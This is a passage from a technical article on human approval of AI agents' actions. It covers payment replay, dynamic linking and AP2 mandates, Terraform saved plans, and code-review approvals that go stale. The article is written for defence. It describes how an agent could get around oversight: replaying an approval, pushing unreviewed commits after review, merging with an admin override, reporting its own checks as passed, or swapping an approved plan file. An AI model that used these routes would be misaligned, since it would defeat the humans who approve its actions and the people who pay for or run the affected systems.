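A digest matches every time someone presents it. If an agent uses one approval of a $480 payment twice, both payments match what the person approved, and the supplier receives $960. This reuse of a valid approval is called a replay, and payments need protection against it as well as against changed amounts.

### Codes for one amount and one payee

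When people in Europe pay online, their bank may ask them to confirm the payment with a code or in an app. Article 5 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (European Commission, 2017) sets a rule for this called dynamic linking. The payment provider must tell the payer the amount and the payee, generate a code specific to both, and accept the code only for that amount and payee. Changing either one invalidates the code. The European Banking Authority (EBA) notes that the regulation doesn't prescribe a technical method, so a bank doesn't have to compute the code on the payer's device.

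Suppose a bookkeeper approves a $480 payment to a paper supplier. If the agent then asks the bank to send $4,800, or to send $480 to a different account, the approval code no longer matches the request and the bank refuses it. With an ordinary one-time code, the bank would have accepted either request.

Dynamic linking doesn't cover what the money buys, so the agent could still spend the approved $480 at the right supplier on the wrong goods. Kodathala and colleagues tested approval screens with a simulated approver that sometimes missed details. The approver let through 20% of attacks when the screen showed only the payee and the amount, compared with 6% when it showed every detail. Many of those attacks were emails, where the harmful part was an extra recipient or a changed message.

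### Approving one purchase or setting limits for later ones

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by AI agents, in September 2025. Work on it continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably stop malicious text from taking over an agent, so it treats every language model involved in a purchase as a potential attacker.

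Under AP2, an approval takes the form of a mandate, a signed document that the agent presents when it buys something. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the money. If the user is present, the purchase works like this:

1. The shop signs the final basket, including the price.
2. The user sees the basket on a screen controlled by ordinary code, with no language model involved.
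3. The user approves, and that code signs both mandates. Each contains a hash of the shop's signed basket.
4. The shop compares the hash with its latest version of the basket and refuses the mandate if they differ.

A price change after the approval therefore stops the purchase, and so does a change of goods.

If the user won't be present, they sign "open" mandates that set limits on a later purchase. The limits in AP2's *Payment Mandate* can include the payee, the amount, the dates, the number of payments and a total budget. The agent picks a basket and uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for that exact purchase. The open mandate names this key, so someone who copies the mandate can't use it without that key. In AP2's example, the user allows one pair of gold sneakers from one shop for up to $200, and the agent buys a pair for $199. The open mandates expire an hour after signing.

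This user has approved the limits but never sees the basket. If the shop can't tell whether a basket meets the limits, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the exact purchase.

Kodathala and colleagues tested AP2 version 0.2.0 in October 2026. Its checks rejected every attempt to substitute a payee or disguise an amount. The sample approval screen was weaker. It shows the payee's name, which the merchant chooses, but the check uses an identifier, so two merchants can look the same to the user.

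The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples sets a maximum of 100.50. Software that follows the definition would reject that number or read it as about one dollar. Reading cents as dollars would be worse, since it would turn a limit of 20000 cents ($200) into $20,000.

### Keeping track of a budget

Like the limits on the invoice emails, a total budget needs a running total, because a $1,000 budget covers either of two $600 payments but not both. AP2 requires whoever checks a payment to add up earlier spending under the same mandate. In the October tests, the reference software did this only if the integrator, the developer connecting AP2 to a payment system, stored a record of earlier spending and passed it to the check. Without that record, two payments that together exceeded the budget both went through.

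At least one product, Farigate, has this gap. It checks agents' payments under AP2, but its documentation says that it records budgets and recurrence limits without yet enforcing them. A user who signs a $1,000 budget there would still depend on another system to enforce it.

Replacing a mandate can cause the same problem. Dakota, a service with its own kind of payment mandate, used to require customers to cancel a mandate and create a new one to change a limit. According to Dakota's documentation, this silently gave the agent a fresh budget. Customers can now amend the mandate and keep its spending record. If an agent has spent 9,000 of a monthly limit of 10,000 and the customer raises the limit to 20,000, the agent has 11,000 left. Dakota also counts scheduled payments against the budget for the period in which they fall due, so an agent can't commit the same money twice.

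### Making an approval work only once

A signature doesn't change when someone uses it, so a system needs a separate record of which approvals it has used. In Kodathala and colleagues' formal model of Agent Step-Up, removing the step that marks an approval as used allowed the approved action to run more than once, although the agent still couldn't substitute a different action.

The record needs an expiry time, a status and a nonce that identifies a single approval. A digest can't reliably tell one approval from another. If the bookkeeper has to pay the supplier $480 on each of two invoices and the payment details are the same, the two payments may have the same digest. If each approval has its own nonce, the system can allow both payments and still refuse a third.

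Suppose she approves one payment at 10:00, and at 11:00 two copies of the harness try to make it, perhaps because a server resent her click. If each copy first reads the status and then updates it, both can read "approved" before either writes "used", and both will pay. A conditional update, like the one for cancelling an order, prevents this:

```
UPDATE approvals
SET status = 'used'
WHERE nonce = '7f3a' AND status = 'approved' AND expires_at > now();
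```

The database lets only one request change the row at a time:

| Step | First request | Second request | Saved status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts the update and locks the row | | Approved |
| 2 | | Starts the same update and waits | Approved |
| 3 | Saves the update: one row changed | | Used |
| 4 | Sends the payment | Checks the row again: no rows changed | Used |
| 5 | | Stops without paying | Used |

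The harness pays only if the database reports one changed row. Checking the expiry against the database's clock avoids inconsistent results when servers' clocks differ. Every copy of the harness must also use the same database, because two separate databases could each accept the same approval once.

A budget also needs to be checked and updated in a single step. If two $600 payments arrive together and the system checks both against a spending total of zero, both will pass, even if the budget covers only one and the system stores spending correctly. The database should use one update that adds the new amount only if the resulting total stays within the limit.

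AP2 leaves some of this work to the shopping agent, which must not present another mandate until it has received a receipt rejecting the previous one. Since a compromised model might break this rule, AP2 suggests that ordinary code check each closed mandate before signing it with the agent's key. Payment companies may also refuse overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. Taken literally, the agent's rule would also forbid the second payment under a monthly mandate. AP2 explicitly supports monthly mandates, so developers have to work out how to reconcile the two.

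### If the system crashes during a payment

As with the approved email, if the harness crashes after marking the approval as used, its own records won't show whether it sent the payment. Sending the payment before marking the approval as used doesn't help, because a crash between the two steps would leave the approval ready to use again.

The harness can resend the payment safely if it includes an idempotency key, an identifier like the one that Pan and Hou's tools use to recognise a repeat and return the earlier result:

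| When the harness crashes | If it gives up | If it pays again without a key | If it resends with the same key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sending the payment | Supplier unpaid | Paid once | Paid once |
| After sending, before recording | Paid once | Paid twice | Paid once |

The harness should create the key before the first attempt and save it with the approval. The model shouldn't create the key, since it might create a different one for the retry, as in the bank-transfer trials.

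The rest depends on the service. It must save the key and make the payment as one operation, or a crash could leave one done without the other. It should also reject a request that reuses a key with a different amount or payee. It has to keep each key for longer than the harness might take to recover and retry. If it deletes keys after 24 hours and the harness recovers after two days, the service will treat the retry as a new payment.

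The approval may also expire during the outage. Suppose it expires at 12:00, and the harness crashes at 11:59 and restarts at 12:30. If the first request reached the service, resending it only returns the result. If it didn't, resending it makes a new payment half an hour after the approval expired. The harness should look up the key without making a payment, if the service allows that, and ask the bookkeeper for a new approval if it finds no payment.

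If a service doesn't accept idempotency keys, the harness can search recent payments for the invoice number, but a payment still in progress may not appear. For a large sum, it's safer to leave the payment on hold until someone has checked with the bank. Under AP2's rule about receipts, an agent that receives no receipt must likewise assume that the first purchase may have gone through, so a lost message can delay a purchase but shouldn't cause a second one.

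### How long an approval should last

The time a person has to answer a request and the time the harness has to act on the answer need separate limits. Existing settings vary widely:

| Setting | Length | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's default for an unanswered request | 30 minutes | The time to decide |
| A LangGraph pause | No limit | The time to decide |
| UT Austin's quiz example | 15 minutes | The time to act on an approval |
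| AP2's example open mandates | 1 hour | The time to find and buy the item |
| Claude Code's "don't ask again" for a shell command | Permanent | The life of a standing grant |

AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task. That could be a few minutes for a payment with every detail settled. An agent waiting for concert tickets to go on sale may need weeks, and a mandate for 12 monthly payments has to last about a year.

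A short expiry also helps if the user changes their mind. AP2 advises shopping agents to give users a way to manage active mandates, but leaves management on a separate approval screen outside its specification. If the user cancels a mandate in the agent's app and the shop isn't told, the signature will still look valid to the shop. The expiry date still applies because it is in the mandate itself.

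If an approval expires too soon, the person has to approve the same payment again, and may read it less carefully the second time. The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a time limit on each request and a second reviewer in case the first is unavailable. If nobody answers, the system should normally block the action.

However short the expiry, the harness still needs to check that nobody has paid the invoice in the meantime.

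### Standing grants

The bookkeeper pays the paper supplier every month, and a standing grant would save her a prompt each time. AWS warns that people who must review every action start approving automatically, and it considers standing grants useful for truly routine operations. With a grant, she decides once, before she knows the details of later payments.

AWS recommends these limits:

- Each grant should cover a specific command, resource or pattern of parameters.
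- Higher-risk operations should be ineligible, or need fresh confirmation at set intervals.
- People should be able to review grants and revoke them.
- Nobody should issue a wildcard grant, which approves every future operation of some type whatever its parameters.

AWS classes financial transactions as higher-risk, so a grant for payments would need at least regular confirmation. For the paper supplier, the bookkeeper could allow one payment a month of up to $500, to one bank account, for three months. If the supplier sends new bank details, the grant no longer applies and the bookkeeper gets a prompt. This helps because fraudsters often send false changes of bank details. The grant has to name the account because a fraudster can use the supplier's name.

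Agent Step-Up builds its grants in a similar way. When the user ticks "allow similar", the gateway writes the grant from the action just approved, so the agent can't choose the terms. Recipients and accounts stay fixed, while the amount can vary up to a cap. Each grant applies to one tool in one session and has a maximum number of uses, a maximum total and an expiry time. By default, the user must give a fresh approval once the agent's actions, excluding reads, reach a count of five or a total of $200 within ten minutes. No grant can override that limit.

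There is little evidence that standing grants make people more careful with the remaining prompts. Kodathala and colleagues simulated approvers who became more likely to approve with each prompt. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when approvers saw prompts about everything, and in 31% when they saw prompts only about amounts and new payees. Most of the successful attacks under the narrower rule came from actions that no longer triggered a prompt. The ranking of the policies also changed with the assumed level of fatigue. Grants made no difference in this simulation because none of its tasks repeated a similar action. It therefore didn't test monthly payments, for which a grant makes most sense.

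## Terraform's saved plans: approve, then apply the same plan

A person can check every detail of a payment because there are only a few, but a change to a company's servers can involve hundreds of settings, many of which depend on each other. Terraform, a tool from HashiCorp, works out such a change in advance and can save it as a plan. A person can then approve the plan, and Terraform can apply that same plan later.

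Terraform users write text files, called the configuration, that describe the servers, networks and databases they want. A state file records what Terraform has already created. `terraform plan` compares the configuration with what exists and lists what Terraform would create, change or destroy. `terraform apply` then makes the changes. Plug-ins called providers connect Terraform to each cloud service.

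The list is worth reading because a small edit can have a large effect. In one of HashiCorp's test cases, someone edits the contents of a file, and the plan shows that Terraform will destroy the file and create a new one. Replacing a database this way could lose the data.

### Planning again or saving the plan

Suppose an agent runs `terraform plan` at 10:00 to move the staging website to a larger server. The harness shows the developer the list of changes, which she approves. If the harness runs `terraform apply` at 11:00, Terraform makes a new plan instead of using the one she approved, then displays it and asks for confirmation, according to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*. The developer could spot a difference if she were at the keyboard. But an agent might answer "yes" because she approved the earlier plan, or the harness might use `-auto-approve`, which skips the question.

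Saving the plan avoids this:

```
terraform plan -out=tfplan
terraform show tfplan
terraform apply tfplan
```

The first command saves the plan to a file, the second prints it for the developer, and the third applies it after she approves. Terraform doesn't prompt for confirmation when given a saved plan, because it treats passing the file as the approval. It would also apply the plan if the agent passed the file before anyone had read it, so the harness has to make sure that a person approves first.

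### What a saved plan contains

A saved plan is a zip archive. According to HashiCorp's source code, it contains the list of changes, a copy of the configuration, two copies of the earlier state and the file that locks the provider versions. The list of changes also records the variables' values, where the state is stored and which version of Terraform made the plan. The archive is close to an action manifest and a snapshot in one file.

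| What happens before 11:00 | What Terraform does with the saved plan |
|---|---|
| Another apply changes the state | Refuses it |
| Someone edits the configuration files | Uses the saved copy |
| The harness passes a different variable value on the command line | Refuses it |
| An environment variable supplies a different value | Warns, then uses the saved value |
| Someone installs another version of Terraform | Refuses it |
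| The project selects different provider versions | Refuses it |
| Someone changes a server on the cloud service's website | Doesn't check |
| Someone puts another valid plan in the file | Runs the other plan |

The rules for variables come from HashiCorp's code for applying a plan. In *Getting error (Inconsistent dependency lock file) while terraform apply*, Satish B (2026) describes an automated pipeline in which Terraform rejected a plan over provider versions. The fix given in the error message was to create a new plan.

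### Detecting a stale plan

Every state has a lineage, which is an identifier that stays the same for the life of the state, and a serial number that rises each time Terraform saves a new version. The plan records both. According to a reply to kansberry's *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, Terraform fetches the latest state before applying a saved plan and requires both values to match the plan's exactly.

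In the staging example, the check could work like this:

| Time | Event | Serial in the plan | Serial of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent saves the plan | 41 | 41 |
| 10:10 | The developer approves it | 41 | 41 |
| 10:20 | A colleague applies a change that adds a disk to the same server | 41 | 42 |
| 11:00 | The harness tries to apply the saved plan, and Terraform refuses | 41 | 42 |

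The agent then has to make a new plan from serial 42, and the developer gets a new approval request. HashiCorp tests the same situation in *backend_local_test.go* with a plan at serial 2 and a state at serial 3. Terraform also refuses a plan whose lineage differs from the state's, because that plan belongs to an unrelated state.

This resembles compare-and-swap, except that Terraform relies on a lock to stop other Terraform runs from changing the state between the comparison and the end of the apply. It takes the lock before comparing the serials and releases it when the apply ends. The `-lock=false` option disables locking, which HashiCorp calls dangerous if others might be working on the same state. HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, also rejects a new state whose serial isn't higher than the current one, but a run may already have changed the servers by the time it uploads its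 state.

Terraform releases the state lock when planning ends, so the lock doesn't cover the time a saved plan spends waiting for approval. If the harness ran a plain `terraform apply` and left the confirmation prompt open, Terraform would hold the lock until someone answered, and everyone else who shares that state would have to wait.

A serial number covers the whole state, so the colleague's change would void the plan even if it affected only an unrelated server. The database-wide counter in Zheng and colleagues' tests was similarly broad, and it blocked the most harmless work. *Showing what has changed on stale plan* points out that commands such as `terraform import`, which can add an existing server to the state, also make a plan stale. An apply that changes nothing doesn't change the serial number. Teams can reduce needless refusals by splitting their systems across several smaller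 states, but a change in one state then won't void a plan in another, even if the second depends on the first.

### One use, except after some crashes

A saved plan normally works only once. In *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)*, a user tried to view a plan while Terraform was applying it and found that it was already stale. The apply had changed the state, so the state's serial number no longer matched the one in the plan.

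This protection depends on Terraform being able to save the new state. If Terraform creates a server but then can't reach the place where the state is stored, it writes the state to a local file called errored.tfstate and prints instructions to upload that file before running another apply. If it can't write the local file either, it prints the state on the screen. If the process stops before doing any of this, the stored state may still be at serial 41, and the same plan could create a second server. As with a payment that crashes halfway, someone has to find out what happened before trying again.

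### Changes made outside Terraform

If the colleague adds the disk through the cloud service's website at 10:20, the state stays at serial 41. IBM explains that Terraform detects such changes when it refreshes its information during planning. According to phoenixNAP's *terraform plan Command*, Terraform doesn't check the live cloud again when it applies a saved plan. Terraform would therefore accept the plan at 11:00, and the apply might fail or undo the colleague's work.

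HashiCorp recommends that teams using `-auto-approve` prevent changes outside Terraform, and that advice makes sense for saved plans too. The harness can also make a second plan just before the apply and compare it with the approved one. If they list the same changes, it applies the approved plan. Otherwise it asks the developer again. The infrastructure can still change in the short gap between the second plan and the apply, just as a file can change after it is hashed again before a run.

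### Values nobody has seen yet

Some values don't exist until Terraform has made the change. For example, a cloud service may choose a new server's address when it creates the server, so the plan shows "(known after apply)" instead of the address. According to Terraform's documentation as reproduced by Mintlify, the provider must keep every value that the plan gives but may fill in the unknown ones during the apply.

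An unknown identifier is usually harmless, but an unknown address in a firewall rule can matter. If the rule opens a database to an address that another service will supply during the apply, the developer is approving access for a machine she can't identify. The agent could instead split the change into two plans. Applying the first would obtain the address, and the second would show it in the firewall rule before she approves access.

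### Files that the configuration reads

A saved plan's copy of the configuration doesn't include every file the configuration refers to. Terraform evaluates the configuration once for the plan and again for the apply, so a file that changes in between can produce a different result. Earlier versions relied on the results being the same, but Terraform has checked for differences since version 1.13.0, released on August 20, 2025, according to its changelog (HashiCorp, 2025).

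To do this, Terraform saves a SHA-256 digest of each result in the plan and compares it with the result during the apply. In *Fileexists returns an inconsistent result*, wollo77 reported getting the new error after upgrading. The configuration checked whether a zip file existed, and someone replied that something might have created the file between the plan and the apply.

The check cannot catch every file change. If a file's name depends on a value known only after apply, Terraform first reads the file during the apply, so it has no earlier digest to compare. Version 1.13.5 also allows changes to files that supply a provider's own settings. That probably helps teams whose access tokens expire quickly, but those settings can also determine which cloud account Terraform changes. As in the kubectl example, staging-only credentials would limit the damage.

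A configuration can also run a script on the machine that applies the plan. The plan doesn't show what the script will do, and if Terraform only starts the script by name, the digests don't cover its contents. The harness then needs to protect the script separately, as it would protect migrate.py.

### When the provider contradicts the plan

During the apply, Terraform has the provider plan each change again, now that more values are known. If a value that was fixed in the approved plan comes out differently, Terraform stops with the error "Provider produced inconsistent final plan". *Terraform reports an "inconsistent final plan" if a templatefile changes* describes a case where removing a server changed the contents of a generated file. A provider bug is often the cause of this error, but here the check keeps Terraform from making a change that differs from the approved one.

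Terraform makes a similar comparison after the provider has acted. If the result contradicts the plan, Terraform can report the problem but can't prevent it.

Neither error undoes the changes Terraform has already made. If the plan has eight changes and the sixth fails, the first five normally stay in place. According to HashiCorp's source code, an apply with errors will probably leave a partly updated state. The old plan is then stale, and a new one should show the developer what remains. She may prefer to reverse the first five changes, so the agent shouldn't treat her original approval as permission to make the remaining ones.

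### Protecting the plan file

`terraform apply tfplan` identifies the plan by its filename, and Terraform doesn't sign the file when saving it. An agent that can write to the folder could replace the approved plan with another made at the same serial. The lineage, serial and versions would match, so Terraform would run the replacement.

The harness can protect the saved plan file like any other snapshot, by moving it where the agent can't access it before the developer reads the changes, and checking its digest before the apply. Terraform puts the current time into the archive, so two plans that list identical changes will have different digests. A harness that makes a second plan to look for outside changes therefore has to compare the plans' contents instead of their digests.

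Read access to the plan file should also be restricted. HashiCorp's *Manage sensitive data in your configuration* warns that plans and states can contain passwords and access tokens, and HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* says never to commit a plan to version control. Reviewers should normally get the printed list of changes instead of the file.

Terraform can keep a secret out of the saved plan if the configuration marks its variable as ephemeral. The harness then supplies the value again when it applies the plan. Terraform has no saved value to compare with the new one, so teams should use ephemeral variables for passwords and tokens, not for settings that the developer needs to approve.

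### Letting an agent plan but not apply

A team can run the plan and the apply as separate steps of an automated pipeline, with the developer's approval between them. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* recommends saving the whole working folder after the plan and restoring it at the same path before the apply, because the two steps may run on different machines. A saved plan can refer to other files by their full paths, including files created during planning.

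A saved plan doesn't include corrections committed after it was created, and Terraform won't reject it for that reason, because a commit doesn't change the state's serial. The pipeline should record which commit the plan came from and discard the plan when the branch moves to another commit. It can also hold its own lock, with a time limit, from the plan until the apply.

The plan step doesn't need permission to change anything in the cloud. Britain's Ministry of Justice gives developers who plan on their own machines read-only access, so they can't apply, destroy or import anything from there. Its guidance, last reviewed in July 2026, is for people, but the same division suits an agent. The agent can revise its plan as often as needed, while only the apply step has credentials that can change the servers. That step should run only plans approved by someone with authority over those servers.

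HCP Terraform has a similar preview, called a speculative plan. HashiCorp's *The CLI-driven remote run workflow* explains that anyone allowed to queue plans can request one and that it combines the configuration on their machine with the variables stored in the service. Because a speculative plan is only a preview, the developer should approve the later plan that HCP Terraform will apply.

Read-only access doesn't make planning completely safe. The agent may be able to read secrets in the state. Providers are also programs that run during planning, so an agent that can choose its own provider could run unreviewed code before the developer sees a plan. For this reason, the plan step should also run in a sandbox.

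### How far this works for other actions

Terraform can offer this kind of approval because providers predict the effects of a change, the state has a version number, and Terraform checks the provider's work against the prediction. Terraform can also export the plan as structured data, which a harness could use to list all deletions at the top of the approval request without relying on the agent to mention them.

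Most shell commands have no preview like Terraform's plan, so a harness would have to run them in isolation first, as Caper does. The files and services a command uses also don't share a single serial number.

An email is easy to preview because the developer can read the exact message and the recipients, but there is no state to compare before sending it. If the email says the website is down and a colleague fixes the site at 10:20, the approved message will be wrong at 11:00 even though nobody has changed it. The harness would need a separate check that the site is still down.

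Some tools come closer to Terraform. A database migration tool may be able to print the exact commands it will run and record which migrations have finished. The harness could save those commands, ask the developer to approve them, and run them only if no other migration has finished since they were saved. It would still need separate conditions for the data, since a colleague can add a million customer records without running a migration.

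## Code review: commits pushed after approval

On GitHub, a code reviewer approves a pull request, which proposes merging one branch into another, usually main. The author can keep adding commits to the branch being merged after the reviewer approves. An approval could instead apply only to the commit hash of the code the reviewer read.

Suppose an agent opens pull request 214, which makes migrate.py copy customer records in smaller batches. The identifiers here are the first seven characters of invented hashes:

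| Time | Event | Latest commit | Commit the reviewer read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The reviewer approves the pull request | a1f4c09 | a1f4c09 |
| 10:20 | The agent pushes a commit that changes the database address in config.py | b7e2d51 | a1f4c09 |
| 11:00 | The agent merges the pull request | b7e2d51 | a1f4c09 |

If the repository requires one approval and nothing else, the new address reaches main without review. OpenSSF, an open-source security group, warns in *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* that insecure code can get in this way by accident, or that an attacker can add it just before the merge.

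### What GitHub can check

GitHub's *About protected branches* describes an optional rule that administrators can set on a branch to dismiss stale approvals. GitHub saves the diff (the lines the pull request adds and removes) at the moment of approval. Commit b7e2d51 changes the diff, so GitHub dismisses the approval and blocks the merge until someone approves again. But if the agent had pushed b7e2d51 while the reviewer was still reading a1f4c09, the saved diff might have included a line she never saw.

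Under another optional rule, someone other than the person who made the latest push must approve it. This would also stop the merge at 11:00, because nobody has approved b7e2d51. But older approvals still count. If the repository requires two approvals and two people approved a1f4c09, only one of them has to approve b7e2d51. GitHub calls this rule a compromise for pull requests with many reviewers, and considers dismissing older approvals safer if a team is worried about someone adding unapproved code to an approved pull request.

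The program that performs the merge can add a check of its own. GitHub lets it send the hash that the latest commit must have, and returns the error code 409 if the hashes differ. GitHub's *gh pr merge* documents the same check for the command line:

```
gh pr merge 214 --match-head-commit <full hash of a1f4c09>
```

As with the version number of the customer's order, the harness has to save this hash when it shows the reviewer the code, not look it up just before the merge. GitHub also offers a background merge, which uses the latest commit at the time of the request if the program sends no hash. A push between the request and the merge cancels the merge, but a commit pushed after approval and before the request can still be merged.

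| Check | What the check compares | Would it stop the merge at 11:00? |
|---|---|---|
| One required approval | Nothing about the code | No |
| Dismissing stale approvals | The current diff with the approved diff | Yes |
| Approval of the latest push | Who pushed last with who approved since | Yes |
| Merging on a matching hash | The latest commit with the stated one | Yes, if the stated hash is a1f4c09 |

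A team has to choose all of these. By default, a protection rule only prevents people from deleting the branch or overwriting its history. Administrators are exempt from a rule unless the team extends it to them. The command-line tool has an `--admin` option for merging a pull request that doesn't meet the requirements, and an agent with an administrator's login could use that option to merge b7e2d51.

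GitHub closed two other gaps in June 2023, according to its *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests*. People could previously create a merge on their own machine, include unreviewed changes and push the result to a protected branch. If either of the optional rules is on, GitHub now rejects a merge created this way unless its contents match the merge GitHub would make. GitHub also used to add up approvals from separate pull requests that shared a commit and a target branch, so a team could merge one without enough approvals of its own. GitHub now counts an approval only for the pull request where the reviewer gave it.

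### GitLab and Gerrit

GitLab, another code host, removes approvals by default when someone adds changes to a merge request, according to its *Merge request approval settings* page. In the example, pushing b7e2d51 would therefore void the approval. The page lists these settings for GitLab's paid tiers.

Removing every approval after every commit inconvenienced developers, who often rebase a branch to move its commits onto a newer version of main. Rebasing changes the commit hashes even if the author's edits stay the same. GitLab's *Smarter approval resets in merge requests* describes authors having to collect approvals again although "functionally nothing has changed". From version 16.7, GitLab compares a patch-id, an identifier that Git computes from the diff, and keeps the approvals if it is unchanged.

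The patch-id sometimes changes when the author has edited nothing. In GitLab's *Do not reset merge request approvals when doing a rebase*, a customer reports that merging the main branch into a feature branch sometimes removed approvals. According to the reply, new code from main can shift the edited passages enough to change the patch-id.

GitLab also lets callers specify the commit hash required for a merge. It added the option after a customer pointed out that GitHub's version made merging by software "much safer" (GitLab, *SHA parameter in accept merge request API*).

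Gerrit, a review tool used by the Android project, ties each vote to a patch set, which is one version of a change. A merge normally needs a vote of +2 on the latest patch set. A vote of −2 blocks every later patch set until the reviewer withdraws it, so an objection carries over automatically but an approval has to meet a condition. Each project can set that condition separately for each kind of vote. The defaults for a person's review and for the optional "Verified" vote, which records test results, are:

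| What the new patch set changes | Review vote | Test vote |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except the hash | Kept | Kept |
| The commit message | Lost | Kept |
| The starting point, with no conflicts and an identical diff | Kept | Lost |
| The code | Lost | Lost |

A rebase can make tests fail because the surrounding code is newer, whereas changing only the commit message can't. A reviewer who has read the edits and the message may not need to read them again after a rebase. Gerrit includes the unchanged lines around each edit when it compares diffs, so a review vote lapses if someone has altered the code next to the edit.

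Projects can choose much weaker conditions. One keeps a vote as long as the list of changed files stays the same, which would let the author rewrite any file already on the list. Conditions can also depend on whether the uploader belongs to a certain group. Gerrit's documentation advises identifying the group by a permanent identifier, because another group could later take the name and inherit its exemptions. Bishop and Dilger described the same binding flaw for files.

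### Which edits should void an approval

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Commit b7e2d51 might change only one line, but that line determines which database the migration alters, while a commit that reformats 300 lines might not change what the program does. The author's description is also unreliable, since an agent could label the new database address "minor cleanup".

Software can detect whether a diff has changed since approval, but it usually can't show that the change is harmless. Even a change in spacing can alter what a Python program does, because indentation determines which lines belong to a loop. For code that a company deploys, a sensible rule is to require a new approval whenever the diff changes, and only then. Teams can make exceptions for low-risk files such as documentation, though some text files contain instructions for coding agents and can matter as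 much as code.

Under this rule, if the author of a pull request with two approvals corrects a typo in a comment, both reviewers have to stop what they are doing and approve again. To avoid this, the author may leave the typo alone or fix it in a later pull request. As with Cursor's strict comparison, reviewers who get many trivial requests may start approving without reading.

A harness can reduce the reviewer's work without keeping the old approval by showing her only the difference between a1f4c09 and b7e2d51, so she reads one new line instead of the whole pull request. The author can also collect small corrections and push them together.

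Teams can also spare reviewers by setting GitLab to remove a code owner's approval only when a later commit changes the files that person is responsible for. This works well if the parts of a project are largely independent. But if one person owns migrate.py and another owns config.py, the first person's approval would remain in place after b7e2d51, even though the new address changes what the script does. Changes like this were common in the repositories that Hossen studied.

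Rebasing can also cause approval rules to block or allow the wrong people. By default, GitLab doesn't let the author of a merge request (its name for a pull request) approve it, but other people who add commits can approve it unless the team excludes them too. With that exclusion in place, GitLab's *Allow approvals to persist after rebase* describes a problem in which a reviewer who only rebases the branch loses the right to approve. A rebase also replaces the recorded committer with the person who did the rebase, so someone else who wrote part of the change may regain the right to approve it.

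### When the target branch changes

The merged code can fail even if nobody changes the pull request after approval. Suppose commit a1f4c09 adds a call to `open_db`. At 10:30 a colleague merges pull request 215, which renames that function to `connect_db` and updates every existing call. The two changes affect different lines, so Git combines them without a conflict, but the migration fails at the new call because `open_db` no longer exists. The approval checks all pass because the approved pull request's latest commit and diff haven't changed.

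GitHub can require tests to pass before a merge. In the strict form, which GitHub describes as the default for required tests, the branch must also contain the latest version of main, so the tests run on the combined code and would probably catch the missing function. In the loose form, GitHub accepts test results from before the colleague's merge.

The strict form can be tedious on a busy branch, because each time someone else merges, the author has to update the pull request and wait for the tests again. The author may also lose an approval, since GitHub lists updating the branch among the actions that can change the saved diff.

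A merge queue avoids most of this. Once a pull request meets the branch's requirements, someone with write access adds it to the queue. GitHub then applies the pull request's changes to the latest version of main, together with the changes from any pull requests ahead of it, and runs the tests on the result. If 215 is ahead of 214, the tests for 214 run on main plus both changes. The author doesn't have to update the branch.

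The queue can only find problems the tests cover, and nobody reads the combined code. Suppose 214 adds `wait(30)` between batches while 215 changes the unit of `wait` from seconds to milliseconds. If the tests replace `wait` with a dummy function to save time, both pull requests will pass, and the migration will pause for 30 milliseconds instead of 30 seconds. For code that could do serious damage, a person should look at what has changed in main since the approval, at least in the files the new code calls.

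On GitHub, anyone with write permission can mark a required check as passed unless the team specifies which app must report the result. An agent that can push code could therefore report its own tests as successful. GitHub also accepts a skipped check, so a condition that skips the tests for certain files has the same effect as a pass.

### Approving a build or a deployment

Some projects run tests on an outsider's code only after a maintainer has looked at it, because the test machine may hold passwords. In OpenShift Pipelines, Red Hat's software for automated builds, a maintainer can approve the tests by commenting `/ok-to-test`. Red Hat's *Mitigate the Time-of-Check to Time-of-Use (TOCTOU) race condition vulnerability* explains that GitHub's notification about the comment doesn't include a commit hash. The software has to fetch the pull request's details separately, and the author can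 push another commit before it does. Red Hat added a setting that requires the maintainer to include the hash in the comment.

A label such as "safe to test" leaves a longer gap because it stays on the pull request when new commits arrive. The general risk is that unreviewed code runs with access to the project's secrets. The build software should record the commit hash at approval, fetch exactly that commit, and not apply the approval to any other.

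Trusted Firmware's *Migrate label configs to copy conditions* shows that, on the project's Gerrit server, a review vote carries over after a clean rebase or an edited commit message, but permission to run automated tests carries over only if nothing has changed except the commit hash. The stricter rule makes sense because the tests immediately execute the code, including whatever a rebase has brought in.

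Deployments have the same problem. If a manager approves "deploy main" at 10:00 and the pipeline starts at 11:00, it will also deploy anything colleagues merged in that hour. The request should show her the commit's hash and the changes since the last deployment, and the pipeline should deploy that commit even if main has changed since. If the pipeline builds a container image first, the approval should include the image's digest too. Pinning the project's commit doesn't pin the third-party steps in the pipeline, whose tags can move separately.

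### Pull requests written by GitHub's agent

Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's coding agent, works on a task in the background, opens a pull request and asks for a review. The person who requested the work can approve the pull request, but GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that this approval doesn't count toward the number of approvals the repository requires, so another reviewer has to approve it too. During the 2025 preview, the requester couldn't approve it at all, according to GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*.

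The rule only has an effect if the repository requires approvals and GitHub has a record of who asked for the work. If a different agent opens pull requests from its own account, GitHub may have no record of the developer who asked for them. In that case, the team needs its own rule that someone other than that developer must approve.

A reviewer can also create an approval gap by accident. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) explains that Copilot changes its pull request when someone with write access mentions it in a comment. A reviewer might approve commit a1f4c09 and then write "@copilot please fix the typo in the heading". The agent's next commit should fix the typo but could include other changes. The earlier approval will cover those changes too, unless the team has enabled one of the optional rules.

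Since September 2026, Copilot code review has also been able to give approvals that count toward the required number. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes the feature, which is in preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain file paths. GitHub says that new commits dismiss Copilot's approval "just like a human reviewer's", but new commits dismiss a human's approval only if an optional rule is on, so a team should turn on that rule before relying on the dismissal.

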